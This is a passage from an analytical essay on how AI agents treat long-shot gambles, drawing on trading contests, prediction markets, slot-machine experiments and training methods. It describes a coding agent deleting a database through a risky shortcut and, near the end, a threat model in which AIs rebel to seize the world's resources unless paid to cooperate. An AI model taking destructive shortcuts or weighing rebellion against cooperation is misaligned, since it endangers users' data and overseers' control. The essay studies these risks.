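When shown histories of outcomes, three of the four conversational models appear to overweight small chances, the opposite of what Horowitz and Plonsky found. But for all four, the fitted model's predictions correlate only 0.45 to 0.58 with the actual choices, so the fitted weights describe those choices poorly. The human estimate has a confidence interval of 0.79 to 1.77, so people may either overweight or underweight small chances.

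The three pairs also limit what the histories can show. None includes a chance below 10%, so there is no true long shot. In every pair, the option that wins more often in independent draws also has the higher expected value, so a model that merely counted wins could be mistaken for an expected-value maximiser. In the third pair, for example, B beats A in 18% of draws, while A beats B in 10%.

Random histories can mislead even an agent that calculates perfectly. In the third pair, A has the lower expected value, but it would have the higher average payoff in about 41% of histories with 20 payoffs per option. The study used only four histories of each length for each pair, so a few unusual ones could noticeably affect the results.

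### What a tester must hold fixed

To measure a preference from histories, a tester must match the frequencies in the record to the intended odds. For example, a 20-outcome record of R should contain exactly two payoffs of 57. If the record is random instead, the analysis should use the frequencies the agent actually saw. The tester should also show the same outcomes in several orders, to check whether the agent is responding to the distribution or only to the last few payoffs. In a repeated task, the agent must see the payoffs of both options after every choice.

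Win counts are harder to control. However a tester pairs the outcomes of R and L, R can pay more at most 20% of the time. In general, balancing the wins of two mirror-image gambles with two outcomes each is possible only if the right-skewed one has at least a 25% chance of its higher prize, which limits its skewness to about 1.15. Options A and B from the salience example, with skewness of +0.58 and −0.58, meet this condition. Here is a balanced record of 50 rounds:

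| Number of rounds | A pays | B pays | Higher payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 46 | 39 | A |
| 11 | 46 | 14 | A |
| 25 | 21 | 39 | B |
| 7 | 21 | 14 | A |

Each option pays more than the other in 25 rounds, and their means and variances are still equal. An agent that still chooses A after the tester shuffles the rounds and swaps the labels is not relying on recent outcomes or win counts. To test more extreme long shots, the tester would need to use gambles with more outcomes, or vary the win counts separately and measure their effect.

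The agent could still have misread the record. To check, the tester can ask the agent how often each payoff occurred, and can offer the same choice with a table of counts instead of the history. If the agent chooses A from the counts but B from the history, the format is affecting its choice, and giving it the counts may change its behaviour without changing what it values.

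## What trading, betting and working agents reveal

An agent that trades shares or repairs software faces gambles that nobody designed as a test. The options seldom have equal means or variances, and the agent usually has instructions from its operator. To learn about its attitude to skewness, we need to know its objective, the payoffs it faced, how many separate decisions it made and what it believed at the time. Most published records lack at least one of these.

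### Trading contests

The research lab Nof1 runs Alpha Arena, a trading contest for language models. In its first season, which ended on 3 November 2025, six models each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, all six received the same prompt and only numerical data, such as prices, volumes and technical indicators. Winning meant finishing with the largest balance. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the results that Nof1's founder published:

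| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

Each model made many trades but produced only one final balance, and the trades within an account weren't independent because cryptocurrencies tend to rise and fall together. The standard deviation of the six balances is about $3,400. If six traders with no skill had final balances that varied independently around $10,000 with that standard deviation, following a bell curve, the highest balance would be about $14,300 on average and would have an 83% chance of beating Qwen's. The founder said in an announcement quoted by ForkLog that Qwen took the lead only "at the very end".

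Even a skilled trader's balance doesn't show which gambles the trader took. Suppose a coin costs 100 and its price moves in small steps with no trend. A trader who buys it and plans to sell at 127 or 97 has a 10% chance of gaining 27 and a 90% chance of losing 3, which is gamble R measured from its mean. A trader who plans to sell at 103 or 73 has gamble L. Both bought the same coin at the same price, and the trader with L will usually have the higher balance after one trade. A log of the planned exits would show the difference, if the traders kept to them.

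Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports that Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini bet on falling prices more readily than the other models, while Claude rarely did. Such a bet has a limited gain and a potentially unlimited loss, so it can be left-skewed. But a model that expects prices to fall will also make this bet, whatever its attitude to skew. Nof1 also found that small changes to the prompt affected the models' behaviour, so these differences are harder to attribute to stable preferences.

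A later Alpha Arena contest gave models $10,000 each and two weeks to trade US technology stocks. FT Alphaville's *Claude, make me rich*, citing a Bloomberg report, says the models lost about a third of their combined money and more than four-fifths of the portfolios lost value. The models also made "wildly different decisions when given identical instructions". Running each model many times on the same market data would show how much of that variation comes from randomness in each model's choices.

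Results from currency trading were not entirely consistent with the first season's. The University of Hong Kong reports that in its live test, Qwen gained 9.9% and DeepSeek, which had come second in the crypto contest, lost 15.1%. Taking more risk did not necessarily bring higher returns.

### Portfolios with few stocks

For *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) collected daily stock recommendations from versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They found that the models tended to recommend undiversified portfolios of large companies whose shares had recently risen. According to a summary of the study, ChatGPT 5.0 recommended about twenty assets and put 18–20% of the money in Nvidia. Gemini's median portfolio held 4.5 stocks.

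An agent that likes positive skewness has a reason to hold few stocks, because diversification reduces skewness. If it spreads its money equally over n independent gambles of the same shape, the skewness of the average payoff is the skewness of one gamble divided by √n. The skewness is 2.67 for one R, 1.33 for an average of four and 0.60 for an average of twenty. Real stocks tend to move together, so diversification works less well for them, but it still dilutes the effect of a single big winner.

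A simpler explanation is that the prompt called for a portfolio that would beat a market index over one year, which a fund that copies the index can't do. The choice of companies also fits poorly with a taste for long shots, which would more naturally lead to small, obscure firms than to Nvidia. Carlin and colleagues found that media attention was the main influence on which companies were recommended. Those companies received almost ten times as many news articles as the average firm.

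The study has many daily observations but far fewer independent decisions, since a model that puts a fifth of the money in Nvidia every day may be repeating one opinion about Nvidia. The researchers also do not appear to have asked the models what returns they expected, so the portfolios could reflect optimistic forecasts rather than a liking for risk. The portfolios beat the S&P 500 by about 1.7% over six months, but that fell to an insignificant 0.6% after the researchers adjusted for the type of stock. This is little evidence that the models' forecasts were superior, but the models may still have believed they were.

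Questions about household finances produce different advice from requests for stock picks. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-5.2's advice to households. People who followed it would move towards diversified funds, build larger savings buffers and hold fewer shares as they aged. The two studies used different models and methods, but their contrasting results suggest that we shouldn't infer a fixed attitude to risk from stock picks alone.

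### Long shots in prediction markets

A contract on a prediction market such as Kalshi or Polymarket pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If bettors overpay for unlikely events, contracts on those events return less on average than contracts on likely ones. Economists call this the favourite–longshot bias, and the racetrack odds described earlier are the classic example. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) looks for it on Polymarket, but it studies the market as a whole, and a bias in market prices doesn't show that the AI agents trading there have it too.

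Prediction markets are still a good place to look for it because their contracts come in mirror-image pairs. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening, a Yes contract costs 5 cents and a No contract costs 95 cents. Before fees, both contracts have an expected profit of zero and a standard deviation of about 22 cents, but Yes has a skewness of +4.1 and No has a skewness of −4.1. Choosing between them is therefore like choosing between R and L.

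An agent that buys Yes on an unlikely event may prefer long shots or may just overestimate the chance, so we need its own estimate to interpret the choice. If it estimates the chance at 4% and still buys Yes at 5 cents, on a contract that pays $1, it is paying more than it thinks the contract is worth on average.

Fees can also create an apparent bias. The prompt in *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a test that replays past Kalshi markets, sets the fee for an immediate order at 7% of the price times one minus the price. The fee is therefore a third of a cent on both a 5-cent Yes contract and a 95-cent No contract. Even if the prices are accurate, a buyer loses on average about 6.2% of the total outlay on Yes and 0.35% on No. Long shots then have worse returns even if nobody overestimates or overweights their chances.

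That prompt also requires the agent to maximise profit, trade only when the expected value exceeds the fees and keep at most 20% of its money in one position. An agent that avoids long shots may just be following these rules. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) assigns risk preferences to the language models in its simulated market, so their trades aren't evidence of the models' default preferences.

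The rule that turns forecasts into bets has similar effects. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), an AI forecasting agent traded with real money on Kalshi for a month, using a betting rule that the researchers had derived. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept the forecaster the same and found that different rules for choosing and sizing bets changed the results, although the sample was small. An agent's record of long-shot purchases can therefore depend as much on its software as on the model. *Prediction Arena* (2026) leaves more of these choices to the models, which can search all of Polymarket for trades and buy either side. Their purchases reflect which markets they found as well as which bets they preferred.

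Adding more agents doesn't necessarily add much evidence. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, found an average correlation of 0.70 between the forecasting errors of models that had undergone a common form of preference training. With N equally correlated forecasters, the effective number of independent ones is

N / (1 + (N − 1) × 0.70)

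Ten agents therefore count as 1.4 independent forecasters, and even an unlimited number would count as only 1.43. If ten such agents all buy the same long shot, they may all have made the same forecasting error.

### A slot machine that loses money

Betting experiments can provide far more decisions under known odds. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six language models play a simulated slot machine with a 30% chance of paying three times the stake. The models started with $100 and could stop at any time. Each dollar bet returned 90 cents on average, so stopping immediately gave the highest expected balance.

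Each model played 1,600 games with a fixed $10 bet and 1,600 in which it could bet between $5 and $100. With the fixed bet, the models' bankruptcy rates ranged from 0% to 3.1%. When the models chose their own bets, the rates ranged from 5% to 72%, and Llama 3.1 (8B) had the highest.

Some prompts didn't state the odds, so some models may have kept playing because they believed the machine was profitable. Prompts that gave both the payout and the chance of winning had bankruptcy rates 5 to 8 percentage points lower than other prompts with the same number of added instructions or facts. But ignorance of the odds can't fully explain the bankruptcies, because 42% of games still ended in bankruptcy when the prompt had four additions, including both facts.

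A preference for skewness is not a good explanation either, because each spin has a skewness of +0.87 whatever the stake. The weighting agent from earlier sections, with linear utility and γ = 0.61, wouldn't play, because it gives the 30% chance a weight of about 32% and so values a one-dollar bet at 96 cents.

A follow-up with Llama points instead to what happens after a loss. Llama went bankrupt in 5% of games when it had to keep its first bet, which it could set at up to $70, and in 85% when it could change its bet every round. Raising the limit to its whole balance made no further difference. Telling the models to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between fixed and variable betting in every model that had such a gap.

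The second experiment offered gambles with different shapes. In the version for the two open models, Llama and Gemma 2 (9B), they could leave with their money or choose one of three gambles:

| Chance of winning | Payout per dollar | Standard deviation | Skewness | Value to the weighting agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $9.00 | $2.70 | +2.67 | $1.68 |
| 25% | $3.60 | $1.56 | +1.15 | $1.05 |
| 50% | $1.80 | $0.90 | 0 | $0.76 |

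All three gambles have the same expected loss, but those with higher variance also have higher skewness. The weighting agent chooses the 10% gamble. So does an agent with $100, a $10 stake and utility x², whose expected utility rises with variance but doesn't depend on skewness.

A fourth gamble would distinguish the agent with utility x² from the weighting agent. It would return $1.80 per dollar staked with probability 90%, and otherwise cost a further $7.20 on top of the stake. This gamble would have the same mean and variance as the 10% chance of $9, but the opposite skewness. The agent with utility x² would be indifferent between the two gambles, while the weighting agent would still choose the 10% chance of $9.

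Without a prompt to set a goal, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the gamble with the highest variance in 88% of its decisions, compared with 21% for Llama, 1.6% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.9% for Gemma. Many of the two GPT models' answers were cut off, so their shares are unreliable. The gamble's position in the menu may have contributed to these differences, since it came last for Gemini and Claude and first for Llama and Gemma.

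When the prompt told the six models to set themselves a target, their overall bankruptcy rate rose from about 19% to 36%. A target can make a long shot attractive to an agent that doesn't otherwise like skewness, because a small gain that falls short of the target may be worth little to it. But the models often raised their targets, so the targets didn't serve as fixed stopping points.

### When stated beliefs and choices diverge

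A model's declared goal is a poor guide to when it will stop. Lee and colleagues found that models given the goal-setting prompt raised their goals in 25–37% of games, counting only goals they had stated outright.

*When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) compared eight GPT models' choices with their stated probabilities. Each model completed 100 blocks of six investment decisions, choosing between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. The stock was either good, with a 75% chance of paying $10, or bad, with a 25% chance. The models didn't know which it was, but they saw its payoff after every choice.

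Before each choice, the models looked at a picture and described the memories it brought to mind. The models were told that the picture had nothing to do with the investment. They chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after positive pictures than after negative ones, yet their estimates of the chance that the stock was good hardly changed and stayed close to the correct values.

We can work out what a model should have done if it wanted the most money. If q is the probability that the stock is good, its expected payoff is 10q − 5, which exceeds the bond's $3 only when q is above 80%. After n payoffs, k of them gains, the correct probability is

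q = 1 / (1 + 3^(n − 2k))

The stock is worth buying only after it has had at least two more gains than losses. On average, that condition is met before about 21% of the six choices, but the models bought the stock 46% of the time despite their good estimates.

Belief and choice are not completely separate. In the main experiment, the models gave their estimates after choosing and seeing the new payoff, by which time the picture's influence on their beliefs might have faded. When Zheng asked for the estimate straight after the picture, both the estimate and the choice shifted. He regards this as further evidence that the picture works through the memories it evokes. It also means the later estimate may not match the belief behind the choice.

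The pictures influenced the GPT-5 models less than the older ones. Zheng also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on restaurant reviews. A version trained on positive reviews bought the stock 51% of the time, compared with 42% for one trained on negative reviews.

None of this isolates skewness, because the stock's skewness changes with the chance that it is good. But the method would work for R and L. An experimenter could ask the model for the probability of each payoff before and after it chooses, and see whether its preference changed while its probabilities stayed the same.

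### Contests that reward only first place

The rules of a task can make an agent favour skewed gambles even if it doesn't otherwise prefer them. Suppose the only prize goes to whoever finishes with the most points, and an agent must choose one of the three gambles after its only rival has finished with 50. The agent can win only with R, which pays 57 with probability 10%. If the rival has 32 instead, L is best because it pays 33 with probability 90%, while S would win half the time and R 10% of the time.

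If nineteen rivals each take S independently, at least one of them will almost certainly get 39. A twentieth contestant who also takes S has a 5% chance of winning if the organiser breaks ties at random. Taking R doubles that chance to 10%, and taking L almost never wins.

R isn't the best possible choice here. A gamble that gives 39.18 with a 49% chance and about 21.2 otherwise has the same mean and standard deviation, and its skewness is only 0.04. The higher outcome beats everyone with 39, so this gamble wins about 49% of the time. A contest rewards scoring just above the best rival, and a long shot is useful only when that score is otherwise out of reach.

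This makes Alpha Arena's results harder to interpret. A model trying to finish first had a reason to take long shots when it was far behind and to protect its lead when it was ahead, but a model trying to maximize its expected balance did not.

### Tasks that end when the money runs out

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that maximise their total reward but must stop when their budget reaches zero, a setup they call a survival bandit. An agent that runs out of budget loses all future rewards, which encourages caution, but it doesn't bear any loss beyond its remaining budget, which encourages recklessness.

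Their example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's remaining patience. The assistant has a budget of 10 and one reply left, and it can choose among three kinds of reply:

| Reply | Possible rewards | Expected reward | Expected reward if losses stop at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 with 90%, −20 with 10% | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | 10 with 95%, −100 with 5% | 4.5 | 9 |

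The assistant chooses the third reply even though the second has the higher expected reward for the person it works for. The assistant loses only 10 when the penalty is 100, so making the penalty larger wouldn't help. One remedy that Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose is to reward a safe alternative, in this case by making the request for more detail worth more than 9.

A perfectly rational agent that knows all the odds provably ignores the size of bad outcomes when it has a small budget and few rounds remain. If many rounds remain, under certain conditions it chooses the action most likely to keep it going. With a large enough budget, it goes back to maximising expected reward. Because the proofs assume such an agent, they predict how incentives work but don't establish how a particular language model behaves.

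The same incentives can reverse an agent's choice between R and L. Suppose an agent starts with nothing and must pay 25 out of its winnings to enter the next round. If it can't pay, the task ends and someone else covers the shortfall. R always leaves the agent with a surplus, averaging 5. L leaves it with a surplus of 8 in nine cases out of ten and ends the task in the other.

With one round left, L is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 to the agent, so it prefers L to R. With ten rounds left, choosing R every time is worth 50, while choosing L once and then R is worth 7.2 + 0.9 × 45 = 47.7, because L carries a 10% chance of losing the other nine rounds. Of these two plans, always choosing R is better when six or more rounds remain. The agent is maximising its expected total winnings throughout, though an observer might think its taste for skewness had changed.

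These incentives don't justify the models' slot machine losses. The models could never lose more than their balance, and every bet had a negative expected value, so continuing to bet helped them neither survive nor profit.

### One deleted database and a log of decisions

A coding agent's record is even harder to interpret if all we have is one disaster. Take the shortcut from the first section, which saves 10 minutes with probability 99.5% and otherwise costs 1,000 minutes. Three agents might take it for different reasons:

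- The first knows about the 0.5% chance and accepts it because the expected saving is positive.
- The second thinks the shortcut is completely safe.
- The third would rather not take it but has instructions to finish as fast as possible.

All three have the same 0.5% chance of destroying the data, so an incident wouldn't be evidence for one explanation over the others. A lack of incidents isn't very informative either, because an agent that always takes the shortcut has a 50% chance of completing 138 tasks without a disaster.

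An agent's choices reveal much more about its attitude to risk than the outcomes do. A useful log would record every time the agent could have taken such a shortcut, including the times it declined. For each one, it would list the available options, the instructions, the possible gains and losses, and whether anyone could undo the damage. It would also include the agent's estimate of the odds. The developer would have to ask for this estimate before the agent acted, because an explanation given afterwards, as in the PocketOS case, is weak evidence.

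The log should also include gambles with the opposite skewness. The shortcut has a mirror image with the same mean and variance, which costs 0.1 minutes with probability 99.5% and saves 1,009.9 minutes otherwise. In practice, this could be a six-second search for an existing solution before starting a long job. Different agents would treat the two options differently:

| Agent | Shortcut | Quick search |
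|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected time saved | Takes it | Does it |
| Overweights rare outcomes (linear utility, γ = 0.61) | Refuses | Does it |
| Chooses whatever usually turns out better | Takes it | Skips it |
| Believes that neither rare outcome can happen | Takes it | Skips it |

The last two agents make the same choices, so the log also has to record the agent's estimates to tell them apart. Fifty pairs of such decisions in a test environment, with varied details and neutral instructions, would reveal a strong tendency. The agent probably wouldn't lose any data during the test, since the chance of no loss would be 78% even if it took all fifty shortcuts.

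The same log could show whether a model's answers to questions about R and L predict what it does at work. They may not, because Zheng's models often chose against their own probabilities, and HKU reports that its trading results did not fully match its earlier tests of the models' reasoning. A direct test would compare each model's answers with its later choices in coding or trading tasks whose payoffs have the same shape. It would need more models than most contests include. With six models, even a correlation of 0.8 between answers and choices would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

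## How training sets and changes an agent's attitude to long shots

Instructions can lead an agent to buy long shots. Without instructions about risk, its choices depend largely on its training. Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, which includes many accounts of how people gamble. Developers then train the models further by scoring their attempts at tasks, and some scoring rules reward long shots even if the developers didn't intend this.

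### Copying reported choices

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested how readily GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct copy choices that a prompt attributes to people. They invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one version of the prompt, people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, which is no evidence that they like Tenits more, since 28 is the larger amount. The models still favoured Tenits in their own choices, about as strongly as in the version where people preferred 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas.

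Copying became less common when it cost money. When the prompt described a genuine preference, agents followed it in 37.5% of runs if doing so was free, and in 17% if doing so halved the expected value.

The researchers then told the models about an experiment in which people could accept or refuse coin tosses that won $6 or lost between $2 and $7. Qwen weighted losses about 1.74 times as heavily as gains after reading that people were loss-averse, and about 0.94 times as heavily after reading that they were gain-seeking. GPT-4o's figures were about 1.24 and 1.07. The number of participants in the experiment, 43 or 10,583, made almost no difference.

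Scientific papers in the prompt had a similar effect. Without one, GPT-4o gave losses 1.09 times the weight of gains. This rose to 1.79 when the prompt contained the abstract of a meta-analysis that reported an average of 1.96 for people. The abstract presents loss aversion as a bias, and Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies. But the prompt told the model to answer using only the information provided, so it may have just been following that instruction.

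The figure of 1.09 also counts against a simple version of the prophecy. GPT-4o's training text almost certainly included many papers that put human loss aversion near 2, yet the model gave losses little extra weight until a prompt described the bias. Either the model didn't absorb the bias from those papers or later training removed most of it.

These coin tosses all have even odds, so they don't show whether models copy a taste for long shots. A researcher could test this with the same method by telling a model that most people chose R over L, or L over R, and then offering it the same pair.

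### Scoring the best of several attempts

A developer can let a model attempt each task several times and score only the best attempt. Coding benchmarks often use such a rule, called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts solves it.

For a gamble that pays its higher prize with probability p, the chance that k independent draws all miss that prize is (1 − p)^k. The expected best draw is therefore

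low + [1 − (1 − p)^k] × (high − low)

| Number of draws | Best of R | Best of S | Best of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 32.7 | 34.5 | 32.7 |
| 4 | 37.3 | 37.9 | 33.0 |
| 8 | 44.1 | 38.9 | 33.0 |
| 32 | 56.0 | 39.0 | 33.0 |

With eight draws, R has a 57% chance of paying 57 at least once, while L never pays more than 33. So an agent that maximises the expected best of eight draws chooses R over L, although the two have equal means and variances. The ranking depends on the number of draws, since R and L tie at two draws and R overtakes S only at five.

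The formula is the same as rank-dependent utility with linear utility and the weighting function w(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^k. At k = 8, this function gives a 1% chance a weight of 7.7%, somewhat more than the 5.5% in the 1992 function. But it gives a 50% chance a weight of 99.6%, compared with 42% in the 1992 function. An agent that learned to maximise this score would choose any gamble over a sure payment equal to its mean, whereas people tend to take long shots but are cautious at even odds.

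Such an agent would serve a user badly if the user gets only one attempt. If R's prizes both fell by 11, to 46 and 16, its mean would be only 19, but its expected best of eight would be 33.1, still slightly above L's 33.0. The agent would therefore choose R and give up more than a third of the user's expected payoff.

The objective also gives almost no weight to rare disasters. The coding shortcut from the first section saves 10 minutes with probability 99.5% and otherwise loses 1,000 minutes. The chance that all eight attempts go wrong is less than one in a billion billion, so the best of eight is worth almost exactly 10 minutes, and would be even if the loss were a million minutes. Ignoring the loss is reasonable in a test environment where the developer discards the other seven attempts, but not on a live database.

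Both effects depend on the attempts being independent. If all eight succeed or fail together, the best of eight draws of R is worth only 30. So training on such a score also rewards a model for varying its attempts.

Scoring the worst of k attempts instead gives w(p) = p^k. With k = 2, this is the weighting used by Buchak's cautious agent in the section on weighting. With k = 8, R is worth 27.0, S 21.1 and L 15.9, so R again comes first. An agent that learned from its best attempts and one that learned from its worst therefore both choose R over L. Offering them S or a sure 30 would tell them apart, because only the agent that learned from its best attempts takes S.

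Developers have a good reason to score a model on the best of its k attempts at hard problems, because this directs learning towards problems that the model almost never solves. If the model solves a problem with probability q, a small increase in q raises the best-of-k score by k(1 − q)^(k−1) times that increase. With eight attempts, this factor is about 7.5 when q is 1% and 0.06 when q is 50%.

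A model could learn to explore in this way without coming to prefer R when it has only one attempt. A researcher could test this by fine-tuning two copies of a model on the same tasks, one on its average score and the other on the best of eight attempts, then asking each copy to choose R or L for a single play.

### Adding a steering vector

Developers can also change a model's risk attitude deliberately. One method leaves the model's weights alone and alters its activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes a prompt. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, applied it to Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in four steps:

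1. They asked the model to choose between two gambles, each with its own probabilities of paying $0, $50 and $100.
2. They kept the chosen gamble, replaced the other with a random one and asked again, for 3,000 choices in total. Gambles that the model favours survive longer, so the record shows how strongly it prefers each kind.
3. They asked the model how appealing it found the gambles, recorded its activations and fitted a regression that predicts the preferences from the activations. The regression coefficients form a steering vector.
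4. They added a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model made new choices. A positive multiple should make it seek risk and a negative one should make it avoid risk.

The four new choices included a long shot, a 5% chance of $100 against a sure $5. Another was between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000, and the other two replaced these gains with losses. On average, the vector shifted choices in the intended direction. A vector built from contrasting words, such as "danger" and "safety", had little effect.

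The shift in this average fits a more convex utility function better than stronger distortion of probabilities. A more convex utility function would make all four gambles more attractive. Stronger overweighting of small chances and underweighting of large ones would make the 5% gain and the 80% loss more attractive but the 80% gain and the 5% loss less attractive, so the changes would tend to cancel out in the average.

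But an overall increase in optimism could also explain the results, and so could a vector that raises the chance of choosing option A, which is the gamble in the paper's sample prompt. Separate results for the four choices, with the options in both orders, would help distinguish these explanations.

Steering also changed the model's risk ratings. Zhu and colleagues had it rate 150 activities, such as bungee jumping and betting on horses, from "not at all" to "extremely" risky. The steering vector affected ratings most when they added it at layer 8 of the network, and choices most at layer 39. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, steering changed the ratings but not the choices, because the model took the gamble every time with or without it.

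The effects also reached beyond gambles. When the researchers steered the larger model towards risk, it called stealing a cable connection "a slightly more minor offense compared to some other types of theft".

### Fine-tuning towards a utility function

Fine-tuning removes the need to add a vector each time. Buchanan and Foster trained on menus that listed only means and standard deviations. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, used gambles with explicit payoffs and probabilities, so their training is more relevant to skewness.

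They picked a target utility function, generated the choices that it implies and trained six small open models on them. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to give the target's answer. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, raises the probability of the target's answer relative to the other one, using the original model as a reference. These are the shares of new choices on which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agreed with the target:

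| Target utility function | Supervised | DPO | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 83.4% | 92.2% | 94.3% |
| Risk-seeking (equivalent to x⁶) | 92.3% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| Exponential, mild risk aversion | 73.0% | 92.1% | 98.7% |
| Exponential, strong risk aversion | 68.0% | 90.9% | 98.6% |
| Prospect theory's value function | 85.2% | 92.6% | 94.7% |

The last column falls short of 100% because the target's choices contain some noise.

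These targets differ in curvature, and none of them includes probability weighting, even the one from prospect theory. The chance of the higher prize stays between 20% and 80%, which limits the skewness to between −1.5 and +1.5. High agreement might partly reflect a simple rule of always taking the gamble with less variance. Both gambles have the same expected value in half of the generated questions, so a model that followed this rule would often agree with a risk-averse target.

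Training that reverses a model's attitude to variance could leave its taste for skewness unchanged. The logarithmic and risk-seeking targets both give R a higher value than L (39.5 against 32.4 for the risk-seeking target), so a model that learned either function perfectly would choose R.

Training models to seek risk made them report more willingness to take financial risks and rate risky activities as less risky. Their answers about health, ethics, recreation and social life changed less, perhaps because the training gambles were all about money.

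Instructions alone can greatly change an agent's stated attitude to risk, without any training. On a 13-item risk-tolerance questionnaire for investors, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 with neutral instructions, 15.9 when told to play a cautious person and 44.6 when told to play an aggressive one. But the questionnaire is a poor measure of a taste for long shots. One item offers a choice between a sure $1,000, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 and a 5% chance of $100,000. The 5% chance gets the highest score for risk tolerance, but it also has the highest expected value, so a risk-neutral agent would choose it too.

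Wang and colleagues also put up to 40 of the target's choices in the prompt, but this did not bring the models closer to the target.

### Learning a user's attitude from choices

A developer who can set an agent's attitude to risk must decide whose attitude it should have. If a trading agent risks only its customer's money, the customer's attitude is a natural choice, provided the agent can find out what it is.

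In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared written instructions with example choices as ways to convey a person's attitude to risk to an AI agent. They had 267 American adults make 13 choices between lotteries and write instructions for an agent. The same people then made 13 new choices, which Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict. It was right 65% of the time with no information about the person, 71% with the written instructions and 74% with the first 13 choices. As few as two choices from the harder questions were as useful as the instructions.

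A standard expected-utility model, fitted to each person's first 13 choices, predicted 75% of the new choices. So Claude used the examples about as well as that model did. The small models in the previous experiment could not use examples this way, perhaps because they were less capable or had no room to reason.

People's instructions seem to leave out useful information. When Claude wrote the instructions based on a person's 13 choices, a second agent given only those instructions was right 73% of the time.

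Choices especially helped people who showed Allais-type patterns, which overweighting small probabilities produces. Ellis and Huang counted up to four such patterns per person, and each one lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points with instructions and by 2.6 points with choices. They suggest that these people have more to explain. An expected-utility maximiser only has to describe a utility function, but someone who follows prospect theory must also describe how they weight probabilities.

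The customer may not know which method works better. When one agent was more accurate than the other, only 56% of people delegated to the better one, which is not significantly more than chance. When models were given both instructions and choices and the two conflicted, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. A customer who asks for caution but keeps buying long shots might therefore get different trades from different models.

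An agent can predict a customer's choices well and still serve the customer badly. If a customer buys the obscure asset from the first section because they overestimate its chance of success, an agent that learns from the purchase will copy the mistake. Before treating the purchase as a preference, the agent could ask how likely the customer thinks the asset is to succeed. The agent also needs to consider more than the customer's attitude to risk when other people bear the losses. For example, the user of a coding agent may happily accept a 0.5% risk to data that belong to someone else.

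### Paying AIs that are averse to risk

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue that developers should choose an AI's attitude to long shots themselves, for safety. A future AI might have goals its developers didn't intend and try to seize control of the world's resources, which Thornley and MacAskill call rebellion. Developers could pay AIs to cooperate and, within limits, let them spend the money as they like. But a risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of successful rebellion would want more than half of the world's resources to cooperate.

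They therefore recommend training AIs to have constant absolute risk aversion, with the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments. This is the exponential function from the section on utility, apart from constants that don't affect any choice. Their main example sets α at 0.01. Utility then starts at 0 for an AI with nothing and never exceeds 1, however rich the AI becomes.

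Suppose the AI thinks that rebellion has a 50% chance of success and otherwise leaves it with nothing. It also thinks that there is a 51% chance that the developer will honour a promise to pay x dollars. Rebellion then has an expected utility of at most 0.50, and the AI cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50

This requires x to be more than 100 × ln 51, or about $393.20, so Forethought puts the necessary offer at about $394. If the AI discounts future money at 10% a year, this equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. The size of the prize for rebellion hardly matters because $394 already gives the AI 98% of its maximum utility.

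Forethought gives several reasons for preferring this function to other kinds of risk aversion. An AI with this function would not take more risks as it grew richer, as it would with log utility. Trainers can also identify the correct choice without knowing how much wealth the AI thinks it has. And repeating a gamble gives the AI no reason to be less cautious. If it values S at 29.6, it values a hundred independent plays of S at exactly 2,960, so it would still prefer a sure 3,000.

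A wide range of α values could work. At α = 0.000001, the AI is almost risk-neutral about sums of $1,000, and the necessary payment rises to about $3.94 million, which might still be affordable for a very productive AI. If α is too high, the AI prefers small, likely gains from misbehaviour. Forethought's example is stealing $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of cooperating for $394. The AI cooperates at α = 0.01 but would steal at values above about 0.072.

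This kind of risk aversion has little effect on small gambles. At α = 0.01, the AI values R at $29.63, S at $29.60 and L at $29.56. But it would strongly resist long shots with large prizes. A 1% chance of $1,000, or of any larger prize, is worth only about $1 to it.

### What overweighting does to the payment

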